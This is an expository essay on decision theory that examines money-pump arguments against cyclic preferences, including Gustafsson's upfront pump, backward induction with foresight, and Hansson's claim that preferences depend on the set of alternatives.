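# Money-pump arguments and the dependence of preferences on the set of options

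## What are preferences, options and cycles?

Preferences are cyclic when they run in a circle, as when a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Many philosophers and economists think such preferences are irrational. Their best-known argument is the money pump, a series of trades in which the person pays to get back what she started with. But a person can have cyclic preferences without being confused. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of three cups of coffee, A, B and C, with one, two and three lumps of sugar. The drinker can't taste the difference between A and B or between B and C, so in each pair she prefers the cup with less sugar, to limit her intake. She can taste the difference between A and C, and she prefers C because she has a sweet tooth. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

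Each comparison seems reasonable on its own. She prefers one lump to two because she has less sugar and cannot taste the difference, and she prefers two to three for the same reason. She prefers three to one because she enjoys the sweeter cup more and thinks it worth the extra sugar. Her preferences form a cycle because she gives no weight to a difference too small to taste, but two such differences together are large enough to taste and matter more to her than the extra sugar.

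Majority rule, like thresholds, can produce cycles. Suppose that a third of voters rank three policies A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Gustafsson imagines a dedicated democrat who adopts the majority's preference between each pair. Her preferences are cyclic, although none of her fellow voters' are. The same can happen to someone who compares options on three criteria and, for each pair, prefers the option that does better on at least two of them.

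### Preference, indifference and gaps

One relation is enough to define the rest of the vocabulary. Let X ≿ Y mean that X is at least as preferred as Y, for some particular person. Then:

- she strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y) if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not;
- she is indifferent between them (X ∼ Y) if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X both hold;
- she has a preferential gap between them (X ∥ Y) if neither holds.

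Indifference and gaps look alike to an observer, because in both cases the person has no strict preference and may as well pick either option. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates a gap with someone who has to choose between an apple and an orange and cannot compare them because they are so different. She differs from an indifferent person in how she reacts to a souring, which is a version of an option that is worse in one respect she cares about, such as price, and otherwise the same. If she is indifferent between two apples, adding a penny to the price of one makes her prefer the other, but adding a penny to the price of the apple does not make her prefer the orange. Gustafsson stipulates this difference as part of what he means by a gap. He needs some such stipulation because otherwise a person could replace every indifference in her ranking with a gap and be no more open to exploitation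 than before, so the distinction would have no practical content.

### Completeness, transitivity and acyclicity

With those terms in hand, there are three conditions that a theorist might impose on a rational person's preferences:

- completeness: for any two options X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X (or both);
- transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z;
- acyclicity: if X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

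The person who does not rank the apple against the orange violates only completeness. Without that ranking, she has no chain of comparisons that could violate transitivity.

Preferences can fail to be transitive without containing a cycle. Suppose the coffee drinker now cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump (A) and two (B), and between two and three (C), but she prefers three to one. Her preferences have no gaps, and they contain no cycle of strict preferences because she has only one strict preference. But they are not transitive, because A ≿ B and B ≿ C hold while A ≿ C does not.

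The original drinker, who also watches her sugar, violates acyclicity. She violates transitivity too, because A ≿ B and B ≿ C would then require A ≿ C, but she strictly prefers C to A. Anyone with a cycle violates transitivity in this way, so transitivity is the stronger condition. A cycle can contain three or more options, but not two, because the definition of strict preference rules out preferring X to Y and Y to X at once.

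In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. On this reading, completeness doesn't require everyone to already hold an opinion about every pair of things in the world. He compares this to a pocket calculator, which doesn't store a list of all possible sums but has a procedure for working out any sum that someone enters. Completeness and transitivity are two of the four axioms from which he derives expected utility theory, on which a rational person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes.

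### From a ranking to a choice

Mathematically, a preference relation is a set of ordered pairs. The coffee drinker's strict preference is the set {(A, B), (B, C), (C, A)}, where the pair (A, B) means that she prefers A to B. The relation's domain is the set of things it ranks, here the three cups.

Specifying a preference relation includes specifying its domain, the set of options on which it is defined. If a relation is complete on a domain that contains coffee, adding tea to the domain without adding any pairs to the relation makes it incomplete, because no pair relates tea to coffee. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, include the domain in their definition of a rational ranking, which consists of a set K of alternatives and relations of preference and equivalence on K. They require comparability only within K, so they can reply to someone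 who doubts that the Venus de Milo and Don Giovanni are comparable that the two need not belong to the same K. Hansson (1999), in *Preferences and Alternatives*, calls it a trivial insight that a relation is unspecified until its domain is specified, and then uses this insight against the money-pump argument.

A menu, or option set, is the set of alternatives a person can choose from on a given occasion. A choice function C assigns to each menu S a set C(S), which consists of the options in S that she may choose. C(S) must contain at least one option, and if it contains several, they are equally acceptable. Choices are different from preferences, so a theorist needs a rule to get from one to the other. The obvious rule, which Davidson and colleagues adopted as their account of rational choice, is that C(S) consists of the options in S to which she prefers no other option in S.

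When the ranking is complete and transitive and the domain is finite, this rule always yields at least one option. Suppose she goes through the menu one option at a time, keeping the best so far and swapping only for an option she strictly prefers. By transitivity, the option she ends with is at least as preferred as every option she passed over.

Such a ranking also lets us assign every option a utility number. Let u(X) be the number of options in the domain, including X itself, that X is at least as preferred as. If someone prefers tea to coffee, is indifferent between coffee and cocoa, and prefers both to water, then tea gets 4, coffee and cocoa get 3 each, and water gets 1. In general, if X ≿ Y, then by transitivity X is at least as preferred as everything that Y is at least as preferred as, so u(X) ≥ u(Y). If X ≿ Y fails, then Y ≻ X by completeness, and Y's count includes everything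 in X's count and also Y itself, so u(Y) > u(X). So X ≿ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y), and picking the best option on a menu is the same as picking the one with the highest number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 100, 7, 7 and 2 would represent the same preferences.

The coffee drinker takes A from the menu {A, B}, B from {B, C}, and C from {A, C}. The rule selects nothing from {A, B, C}, because she prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C. If she goes through the cups one at a time, she ends up with whichever cup came last. For example, if she starts with A and B, she keeps A and then gives it up for C, although she prefers B to C and has just put B aside. No utility function can represent her preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

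Preferences that violate completeness or transitivity cause this trouble only if they contain a cycle. Suppose that for every option on a finite menu, the person preferred some other option on it. She could keep stepping from each option to a preferred one, and after finitely many steps she would return to an option she had already visited, completing a cycle. So acyclicity guarantees a choice from every finite menu. The drinker who cares only about taste may take either B or C from the three cups, even though she has no utility function (A and B would need equal numbers, as would B and C, yet C's would have to exceed A's). This fits Hansson's claim, in *Decision theoretic foundations for axioms of rational preference*, that guiding choice in a single decision problem takes much less than completeness and transitivity.

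A person with a cycle will still take one of the three cups, and theorists have proposed other rules for which one she may take. Under the uncovered-choice rule, which Gustafsson discusses, she should pass over X only if there is an available Y that she prefers both to X and to everything she prefers X to. This excludes none of the three cups. She prefers C to A, but she also prefers A to B and does not prefer C to B, so the rule does not exclude A. The same reasoning applies to B and C. Hansson, in *Preference-based choice functions*, constructed a different rule, meant to give reasonable results even for preferences with gaps and cycles.

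Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, also raises a more basic objection to the claim that a cycle leaves no best option. The claim assumes that the drinker's preferences between two cups still hold when she chooses among all three. If they don't, she might choose one of the three and be quite satisfied with it.

Choices are also the usual evidence for preferences, which makes a cycle hard to establish. Observing someone choose A over B, B over C and C over A takes three occasions, and each choice might come from a momentary ranking that has no cycle. Partly for this reason, Davidson and colleagues preferred to think of preferences as dispositions that a person has over a period of time, with particular choices as evidence for them. They would reconsider a judgment that someone was irrational if they learned that he had changed his mind between choices.

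### Where the exploitation argument came from

The idea that incoherence exposes a person to a sure loss goes back at least to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In an essay published in 1931, he remarked that a cunning bettor could make a book against someone who broke certain laws, that is, arrange a set of bets on which the person would lose whatever happened. Hansson takes Ramsey to mean the transitivity of preference, while Wakker, in *History of the Term Dutch Book*, takes him to mean the laws of probability. The worked example with trades came in 1955 from Davidson and colleagues, who credited the inspiration to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Their Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but he thinks a $1,000 difference outweighs rank, so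 his preferences form a cycle. A department head charges him $25 for each move around it. It isn't clear how much Davidson and colleagues wanted this story to prove. Just before it, they argue that Mr. S. can make no rational choice among the three jobs, since whichever he takes, he will prefer another. Gustafsson notes that the payments may have been there only to illustrate that point. The name "money pump" dates from a 1965 work by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

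If a clever enough dealer can take money from anyone whose preferences form a cycle, does that show that the preferences are irrational, or only that the person who has them should be careful about whom she trades with? The dealer also offers her options outside the three cups she ranked, such as cup C together with a bill she has already paid. Does she have definite preferences before someone specifies the options?

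## How does a money pump work, and does foresight stop it?

Gustafsson opens his book with a version of the story about Mr. S. and the three jobs. A dean has three contracts for a professor. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor has the same cyclic preferences as Mr. S., preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

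She starts with A. The dean offers to replace it with C for $20, and she pays because she prefers C. She then pays him another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. After three swaps she has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean is offering her C again.

A single payment is enough to leave her with A and less money when she could have kept A for free, so Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, charge only for the last swap.

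The professor pays because she treats each offer as if it were the only choice she would ever make, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. She can still end up paying if she instead looks at all the possible outcomes, picks one she likes, and plans to reach it. Suppose she uses the uncovered-choice rule, which lets her pick B, and so plans to swap twice and stop. Once she holds B, she can no longer keep A for free. She can have B, or A at a price, and she prefers A at a price, so she drops her plan and pays.

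### Reasoning backwards from the last offer

The obvious objection is that the dean knows what he will offer and the professor doesn't. Losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who sees the offers coming can refuse to trade. Defenders of the money-pump argument now accept that the victim must know the whole sequence of offers before her first choice.

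With that knowledge she can use backward induction. She asks what she would do at the last offer, takes the answer as given when she considers the offer before it, and continues in this way back to the first. In the dean's office, the number of swaps she makes fixes where she ends up:

| Swaps | Contract she holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A (full professor, $5,000) | $0 |
| 1 | C (assistant professor, $6,000) | $20 |
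| 2 | B (associate professor, $5,500) | $40 |
| 3 | A (full professor, $5,000) | $60 |

Here "C − $20" means contract C after she has paid $20, and so on. Suppose the payments are too small to change her cyclic preferences, so she prefers C − $20 to A, B − $40 to C − $20, and A − $60 to B − $40. She also prefers C − $20 to A − $60. If she refuses an offer, the meeting ends.

At the third offer she would hold B, having paid $40. She would accept, because she prefers A − $60 to B − $40. At the second offer she would hold C, having paid $20. Accepting would lead her to accept the third offer too and finish with A − $60. She would refuse, because she prefers to finish with C − $20. The first offer is therefore a choice between C − $20 and A, and she prefers C − $20. She accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and ends up as an assistant professor who has paid $20.

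She has paid, as anyone might, for a job she prefers to the one she gave up, rather than for one she could have kept for free. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz shows that this holds however long the cycle is and however many rounds the dean has planned. Someone who reasons backwards knows what her first swap will lead to, so she makes it only if she prefers that outcome to what she already has. The philosopher Edward McClennen had argued in 1990 that foresight stops the pump, as had Rabinowicz in 1995.

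### A dean who keeps asking

The professor escapes because her refusal ends the meeting. In 1997 Rabinowicz noticed that a more persistent dean could still get her money. Suppose the dean will make exactly three offers. If she accepts one, he moves on to the next contract in the cycle, and if she refuses, he makes the same offer again. The table still gives the outcomes, because they depend only on the number of swaps.

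At the last stage she accepts whatever he offers, because she prefers it to what she holds and no more offers will follow. At the second stage she knows this. If she has already swapped once, accepting means three swaps in all and refusing means two, so she accepts because she prefers A − $60 to B − $40. If she hasn't swapped yet, accepting means two swaps and refusing means one, so she accepts because she prefers B − $40 to C − $20. At the first stage, then, accepting leads to three swaps and refusing to two, and she accepts because she prefers A − $60 to B − $40. She ends up with the job she started with and has paid $60, even though she foresaw every step.

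The same reasoning works for any number of offers. If she expects to accept every later offer, accepting the current one adds one swap to the total, and she always prefers the result of one more swap. With three hundred offers, she would go round the cycle a hundred times and pay $6,000, as long as the payments didn't change her preferences.

Being able to choose sensibly among all three contracts at once doesn't help her, because the dean offers her only two at a time. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if some option in it is still worth choosing from the whole set, and vicious if none is. The dean can exploit someone whose preferences form either kind of cycle.

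The weak point is an assumption she has to make about her own later choices. By backward induction, refusing the first offer is irrational. But to work out where refusing would lead, she has to assume that after this irrational refusal she would choose rationally again and keep expecting herself to. It is unclear why she should assume this. The economist Ken Binmore and others had raised this problem for backward induction in general in the 1980s.

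Gustafsson shows how such doubts can block the pump. Suppose the professor believes that if she accepted the first offer, she would then stubbornly refuse B twice and finish with C − $20. She also believes that if she refused the first offer, she would accept the other two and finish with B − $40. She prefers B − $40, so she should refuse. Accepting is then irrational, so she would be stubborn only after an irrational choice. Her beliefs are consistent, and it is hard to call them irrational. She still pays $40 for a job she likes less than the one she came with. But the argument works only if she pays for something she could have kept for free, and she hasn't done that.

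Rabinowicz thought that in a short sequence one lapse might not shake the agent's confidence in her own rationality, because she could put it down to a mistake she won't repeat. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, replies that this depends on the person. Someone with only a weak conviction of her own rationality might lose it after one mistake, and someone who has irrationally refused two offers in a row would find it quite a coincidence if both were isolated slips. Dougherty also criticizes Rabinowicz for claiming that only the final offer can follow an irrational choice. This criticism seems unfair, since Rabinowicz made the claim about the standard pump, where it is true.

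### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz repair the pump by putting the payment first and by letting acceptances, instead of refusals, end the meeting. The professor again holds A, and the dean tells her in advance what he will offer:

1. She can pay $20 and keep A. If she does, the meeting is over.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge. If she does, the meeting is over.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge. If she refuses this too, she keeps A for free.

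At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So at the second offer, refusing would get her C and accepting would get her B, and she prefers B. At the first offer, then, refusing would get her B and accepting gets her A − $20. She prefers A − $20, for the same reason she paid for A in the original story. So she pays $20 for a contract she already had and could have kept by refusing all three offers.

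At each offer, backward induction leads her to accept, and accepting ends the sequence. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call decision problems with this feature BI-terminating. The feature seems at first to make the trust problem worse. She can reach the second and third offers only by refusing the earlier ones, which is irrational by backward induction. If she can't trust herself after an irrational choice, it is unclear how she can predict that she would take B.

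She can use a proof by contradiction instead of predicting it outright. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. She would then reach the second offer without having made a mistake, still rational and still trusting herself. If refusing that offer were rational too, she would reach the third without a mistake and take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer isn't rational, and she would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore get her B when she could have had A − $20, which she prefers. So refusing the first offer isn't rational, which contradicts the supposition.

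A rational person can't avoid this by counting on her own stubbornness. Suppose she believes that if she refuses once she will refuse three times, and so keep A for free. If she were right, refusing the first offer would be rational, since she prefers A to A − $20. But she would then face the second offer as a rational person who has made no mistakes, and a rational person with her preferences takes B.

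The proof requires her to be rational, and to expect to be, only at points she can reach without an irrational choice. No such proof works for the persistent dean. Showing that it is irrational to refuse his first offer requires comparing refusing with accepting, and the value of accepting depends on what she would do at the next two offers. If accepting is itself irrational, she might do anything at those offers. In the upfront pump, accepting leads straight to a fixed outcome, so there are no later choices to predict.

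Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, also avoid assuming that people expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice. Their argument concerns people who would rather bet on a draw from an urn they know is half red than bet on either colour from an urn whose mix they don't know.

A longer cycle only requires more offers, and the losses can be much larger. Suppose she would always pay one cent more for the contract she prefers, whatever the contracts cost. The dean can open by demanding $1,000,000.02 to let her keep A. If she refuses, he will offer B for a cent less, then C for a cent less than that, and so on through about a hundred million offers, ending with C for one cent. By the same reasoning, she pays the million at once. Presumably nobody on $5,000 a year has preferences like that, but the argument doesn't depend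 on them. As Schick pointed out, it is enough that she pays anything for something she could have kept for free.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule called self-regulation that would protect her. Under this rule she avoids, where she can, any choice that might lead, through rationally permissible later choices, to an outcome she would not have picked from the full list. She would not pick A − $20 from a list that also includes A, so she refuses the dean's first offer and ends up with B. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction applies to her too, so she saves her money only by choosing irrationally. This reply will persuade only someone who already accepts backward induction in such cases.

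His other reply is a pump that works even if she follows the rule. The professor has a lottery ticket with equal chances of A, B and C. She can pay $20 now to keep the ticket and hear no more offers. If she refuses, the dean waits for the draw and then offers, for $40, to replace the contract she has won with one she prefers. She would accept this offer whichever contract she had won. Refusing to pay the $20 therefore gives her equal chances of the same three contracts and a certain loss of $40, which is worse than the same chances and a loss of $20. So she pays the $20. Self-regulation can't help her, because she wouldn't choose the ticket with either charge from a list that included the ticket for free.

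### Pumps without backward induction

Dougherty's argument relies on dominance instead of backward induction. His example is Jones, who prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and who has a pint of each. A seller offers her three trades. She can give a pint of vanilla and some money for a pint of strawberry, a pint of strawberry for one of chocolate, and a pint of chocolate for one of vanilla. Whatever she does about the other two trades, making the first leaves her with one more pint of strawberry, one less of vanilla and slightly less money than declining it would, and she prefers that. Similar reasoning applies to the other two trades. So accepting each trade is the dominant option, meaning that it is better for her whatever else she does. But accepting all three leaves her with a pint of each again and less money.

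This argument applies to fewer people, because it requires that the goods come in interchangeable units and that Jones keep the same preferences between flavours however many pints she has. It doesn't apply to someone whose preferences run in a circle for single pints but not once she has two or more. Dougherty finds this unsatisfying, because that person's preferences seem irrational too.

Dominance reasoning also fails if one trade affects whether she makes the others. If accepting the first would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, she is really choosing between a pint of each with less money and a pint of each with all her money, and she should refuse. Dougherty rules this out by supposing that she chooses only on her preferences and that trading doesn't change them. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that this is enough, because an earlier choice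 might make her less rational, and she might then turn down trades she wants.

In a pump described by the philosopher John Cantwell, the agent first picks which of three choices to face: A at a small charge or B for free, B at a small charge or C for free, or C at a small charge or A for free. In each she prefers to pay, so she always pays for something she could have had for free by picking differently at the start. But if she owned A to begin with, she may end up with C at a small charge, which she prefers to A, so it isn't clear that anyone has exploited her.

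### What the upfront pump assumes

Gustafsson rests his case against cyclic preferences on the upfront pump, and he lists what the argument needs:

- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free by walking away from every offer.
- Backward induction: a rational person predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least where she can get to those choices without having chosen irrationally.
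- Separability: what is rational at a point of choice depends only on what she can still reach from it.
- A price for every strict preference: if she prefers X to Y, there is some souring of X that she still prefers to Y.
- Possibility: the sequence of offers could occur.
- Preferential invulnerability: if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation.

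Without the price premise, she could escape by never paying for anything. The premise doesn't hold for someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as whole cents. Gustafsson suggests giving such a person a small chance of a loss instead of a certain loss. The dean would then collect only sometimes but would still risk nothing. The premise also introduces options that she hadn't ranked, such as A − $20, which Hansson objects to.

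Separability rules out a professor who would refuse C at the third offer because she had planned to keep A. McClennen and other defenders of resolute choice think a rational person can stick to her plan in this way. Other critics question how the outcomes are described. Perhaps the professor prefers A − $20 to B, but prefers B to paying $20 for a job she could have kept for free.

Assuming that the offers are possible is probably harmless for contracts, but Gustafsson discusses a harder case from population ethics. Many people prefer A, a large, very happy population, to B, a much larger one whose members all have lives barely worth living. They prefer B to C, which has the same people as B, but with A's members very happy and everyone else slightly worse off than in B, though still with lives worth living. And they prefer C to A, since C only adds lives that are worth living. These preferences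 form a cycle. But if a person could not have existed without the exact chain of causes that produced her, the same extra people could not exist on different branches of a decision tree, so nobody could make the offers. Gustafsson thinks this view of identity is dubious.

Unexploitability is narrower than the requirement that a rational person never miss a sure gain, which can be impossible to meet. Imagine that the dean offers the professor a bonus, then a larger one, and so on without end, but takes everything back and adds a charge if she never stops accepting. Wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later, so she misses a sure gain whatever she does. There is nothing wrong with preferring more money to less, and if missing a sure gain were a sign of irrationality, everyone would count as irrational. She can still avoid paying for what she already has by walking away. The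 distinction also matters for cyclic preferences, because Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe an earlier BI-terminating sequence in which a person with such preferences misses a bonus but pays nobody. The upfront pump turns that missed bonus into a payment.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma objects to combining backward induction with a ban on bad sequences of choices, arguing that they rely on standards of rationality that can conflict. Backward induction makes sense if being rational means serving, at each moment, one's preferences over the options still open, while the ban makes sense if it means serving one's preferences over the options open at the start. Gustafsson replies that these standards never conflict for people who conform to expected utility theory, and that anyone whose preferences force her to violate one of them is irrational, which is what he set out to show. He adds that unexploitability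 is a weaker condition than the ban Thoma discusses.

### Rare deans and the professor's first choice

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a person may think she is unlikely ever to face a scheme like the dean's, and Derek Parfit pointed out that cyclic preferences may also have good effects. Gustafsson replies that his argument isn't about how much money a cycle is likely to cost. He defends preferential invulnerability with the idea that there is "no rational luck", which means that if two professors have the same preferences and only one of them has an appointment with the dean, either both have irrational preferences or neither does.

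Anyone who thinks rationality means doing well in the situations one is likely to face will reject this premise and take the pump to show only that cyclic preferences carry a small risk.

On this view, the professor makes no mistake in paying the $20. When the dean makes his first offer, she can't make her later self refuse the next two, and given what she would do, A − $20 is the best she can get. Some philosophers conclude that the pump reveals nothing irrational. Gustafsson agrees that her first choice seems rational given her preferences, but he is criticising the preferences. She can't count on herself to keep A for free because she prefers C to A and B to C. A colleague who ranked the contracts A, B, C from best to worst would refuse all three offers and keep A. The professor could revise her preferences when she sees the dean coming, but if she has to give up the cycle to keep her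 money, Gustafsson thinks the argument has succeeded.

Rabinowicz built a money pump that works even on agents with foresight, but he still doubted that it proves cyclic preferences irrational. He thinks we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its effects, and cyclic preferences might have good grounds when the options differ in several respects. He compares this case to that of a person who fears that someone will brainwash her tomorrow into doubting a hypothesis. She thinks there is a one in five chance that she will then put its probability at 50%, and that if she does, its real probability will be 75%.

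Today a bookmaker sells her two bets. One costs 1 and pays 5 if her probability for the hypothesis drops to 50%. The other costs 15 and pays 20 if the hypothesis is true, with a refund if her probability doesn't drop. She considers both bets fair today. If her probability doesn't drop, she loses 1. If it does, she gains 4 on the first bet but loses 5 on the second, because she will sell it back for 10, a price she will then consider fair. She loses 1 either way, although her opinions today are perfectly reasonable. Foresight doesn't protect her if the bookmaker adds a small reward to each bet and will make tomorrow's offer whatever she does today.

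Rabinowicz concedes that this comparison is open to objection, because a person with cyclic preferences doesn't expect her judgment to get worse. So he turns to a married couple who own their property in common. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can swap x for y with the wife, y for z with the husband, and z for x with the wife, charging a fee each time, though neither spouse has cyclic preferences. Each spouse acts rationally, but the couple loses money. Rabinowicz thinks the same can happen with one person's decisions at different times, because rationality applies to each decision separately and doesn't require control over one's future choices.

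But the couple loses money because husband and wife disagree. The professor has the same preferences over every pair of contracts at the first offer and the third, and she still loses money. Gustafsson makes a similar point against philosophers who compare a person's successive selves to players with conflicting interests. Since the professor's preferences stay the same, her ranking is the natural thing to blame, though this doesn't refute the view that a ranking could be both exploitable and well grounded. In their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether exploitability shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

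## Is a preference well defined before the alternatives are listed?

The professor ranked three contracts, but the dean also offers her an option that wasn't among them, contract A with a $20 payment attached. Hansson thinks the money-pump argument depends on additions like this one. In *Preferences and Alternatives*, which takes its discussion of money pumps from an article he published in 1993, he argues that a statement of someone's preferences isn't precise enough unless we know which alternatives it covers. He therefore advises asking what the alternatives are whenever somebody tells you what the preferences are.

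Few people would dispute that a preference relation needs a domain, but it does not follow that enlarging the domain changes the preferences already in it. A person can rank twenty dishes and use the ranking in any restaurant that serves some of them, and if she later tries a new dish, she can usually add it without reordering the rest. To criticise the money pump, Hansson therefore needs a further claim about what may happen to a rational person's preferences when the domain grows, which his examples are meant to support.

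### One employee, two opposite preferences

Bill is more comfortable with a tie than without one, but he cares even more about dressing like his boss, and his boss doesn't wear a tie. In a conversation about jobs in general, Bill correctly says that he prefers to wear a tie at work, and in one about his current job, he correctly says that he prefers not to.

Hansson leaves the details as an exercise. There are four possible situations, and Bill ranks them like this, from best to worst:

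1. Bill and his boss both wear ties.
2. Neither wears a tie.
3. Only Bill wears a tie.
4. Only his boss wears a tie.

Bill ranks the first two situations above the last two because he prefers to conform, and he orders each pair by comfort. This ranking is complete and transitive. Suppose Bill tells us what he prefers "everything else being equal". If we hold fixed that he dresses like his boss, we are comparing situations 1 and 2, and he prefers to wear a tie. If we hold fixed that his boss has no tie, we are comparing 2 and 3, and he prefers to go without one. His two statements seem to conflict only because he doesn't specify in either one what stays the same.

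The example has the same structure as the philosopher Richard Wollheim's puzzle about a democrat who loses a vote. She favours a policy, the majority rejects it, and she wants the majority to get its way. So she seems to prefer both the policy and its defeat. She prefers its defeat if we hold the result of the vote fixed, but she prefers the policy if we hold fixed whether the authorities respect the vote.

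Hansson makes a similar point about Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice, in which voters rank only the options on the ballot. A committee member may also care about unanimity, and may vote for an option she likes less to achieve it. Arrow's framework cannot represent this preference, so Hansson has voters rank complete patterns of votes. With three voters and majority rule, the member can then prefer the pattern (x, x, x) to (y, x, x), although x wins either way.

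In these cases, a fuller list of alternatives accommodates preferences that seemed contradictory or impossible to express. If it also accommodated a cycle, a person could have cyclic preferences over three things and still be safe from the dealer.

### The stamp collector

Hansson's own money pump is set in a stamp shop. A collector prefers stamp a to b, b to c, and c to a, and she would pay 10 cents to exchange any of them for the one she prefers. She comes in with a, and the dealer leads her through the exchanges as the dean did with the professor, from a to c, then to b, then back to a. She ends up with the stamp she brought and 30 cents less.

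Let (x, v) mean that she owns stamp x and has paid the dealer v cents. She goes from (a, 0) to (c, 10), then to (b, 20), and then to (a, 30). These preferences lead her there:

- (c, 10) ≻ (a, 0)
- (b, 20) ≻ (c, 10)
- (a, 30) ≻ (b, 20)

She started with none of these preferences, since her original ones were about stamps alone. Hansson calls the pairs composite alternatives and points out that the argument involves two preference relations, one over the three stamps and the other over all combinations of a stamp and a sum of money. The argument gets from the first to the second by a rule so natural that it is easy to miss: if she prefers x to y, then (x, v + 10) ≻ (y, v), whatever v is.

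Hansson denies that a rational person has to follow this rule. A person's preferences over a set of alternatives should be precise enough to guide her choice from that set, but they don't have to settle her choices from a new set created by attaching prices. Because a rational person limits the effort she spends on comparisons, her existing preferences often won't be enough to guide her when something new comes up. The collector can live happily with her cycle under normal circumstances, but when the dealer starts making offers, she should think about the whole situation instead of applying a formula. Hansson concludes that money pumps don't exemplify irrational intransitivity, because the preferences in the list "do not coexist". They may instead illustrate how a larger set of alternatives can lead a rational person to change her preferences or make them more specific.

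It matters whether they coexist, because the three preferences on the list form only a chain, with (a, 30) at the top and (a, 0) at the bottom. But the collector would presumably rather have the stamp and her 30 cents than the stamp alone, so (a, 0) ≻ (a, 30), which turns the chain into a cycle. If she had all four preferences at once, they would be cyclic over alternatives that already include the payments, and it would no longer help her to say that the dealer had enlarged the domain.

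### Does the larger ranking contain the cycle?

We can test this defence by asking what her ranking of the composite alternatives could look like. Start with an assumption that says nothing about what she would pay. When two alternatives involve the same payment, she ranks them by the stamps:

(x, v) ≻ (y, v) exactly when x ≻ y.

Then for every sum v,

(a, v) ≻ (b, v) ≻ (c, v) ≻ (a, v).

So the new ranking is also cyclic, with the old cycle repeated at every level of payment. Thinking more carefully about money won't remove these cycles, because the amount of money is the same on both sides of each comparison.

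She can still keep her money by refusing to pay for a stamp she prefers. Suppose she always prefers the alternative with the lower payment and compares the stamps only when the payments are equal. She will then exchange stamps in a circle for as long as the dealer offers free trades, but she will never pay him for one.

She can't make any exceptions, though. Suppose she would pay one cent to have a instead of b. The dealer can take her from (a, 0) to (c, 0) and then to (b, 0) for free, then charge her a cent to swap b for a, which leaves her with (a, 1). Foresight doesn't help, because the upfront pump also requires her to pay for only one of her preferences.

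She can also avoid the pump in another way, by changing how she ranks the stamps. Suppose she values a at 12 cents, b at 6 and c at nothing, and ranks every combination by the value of the stamp minus the payment. Then (a, 0) scores 12 and (c, 10) scores −10, so she turns down the dealer's first offer. Nobody can pump her now, because every trade she accepts raises her score. But (a, 0) also scores higher than (c, 0), so she has reversed her original preference for c over a. She could instead become indifferent between c and a, which would also break the cycle of strict preferences, although there are pumps for that pattern too.

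Re-ranking only the alternatives that involve payments isn't enough either. The dealer's one-cent scheme uses (a, 0), (b, 0), (c, 0) and (a, 1). If the agent keeps the cycle among the first three and prefers (a, 1) to (b, 0), she loses a cent however she ranks everything else. So unless she refuses to pay, she has to change her preferences among the first three, where no payment is involved. But choosing between (a, 0) and (c, 0) seems to be the same as choosing between a and c.

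Hansson says that money pumps may provoke "changes and specifications" in preferences. The collector specifies her preferences when she works out how (c, 10) compares with (a, 0), and changes them when she decides that (a, 0) is better than (c, 0). Specifying them protects her only if she puts no price on any of the three.

The collector's ranking of the stamps could reasonably depend on how much she had to pay if the sums were large. A man might prefer a sports car to a hatchback if either were a gift, but prefer the hatchback if he had to pay so much that he couldn't afford petrol. It is harder to see how a few cents could change which of two stamps is nicer to own. Bill's case is different because his boss's clothes affect how much he wants to wear a tie. Once we describe all four situations, his ranking has no cycle, whereas the collector's ranking still has one unless she gives up a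 preference.

### A price for every strict preference

Gustafsson assumes that a rational person who prefers X to Y would accept some loss, however small, to get X instead of Y. He calls this requirement unidimensional continuity of preference, and it rules out the collector who puts money first. The idea is that anyone who prefers X at all prefers it by some margin, and a small enough loss would not outweigh that margin.

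A footnote cites Hansson's 1993 article for this premise, but Hansson may not have endorsed it. Gustafsson doesn't discuss the objection about alternatives in the main text.

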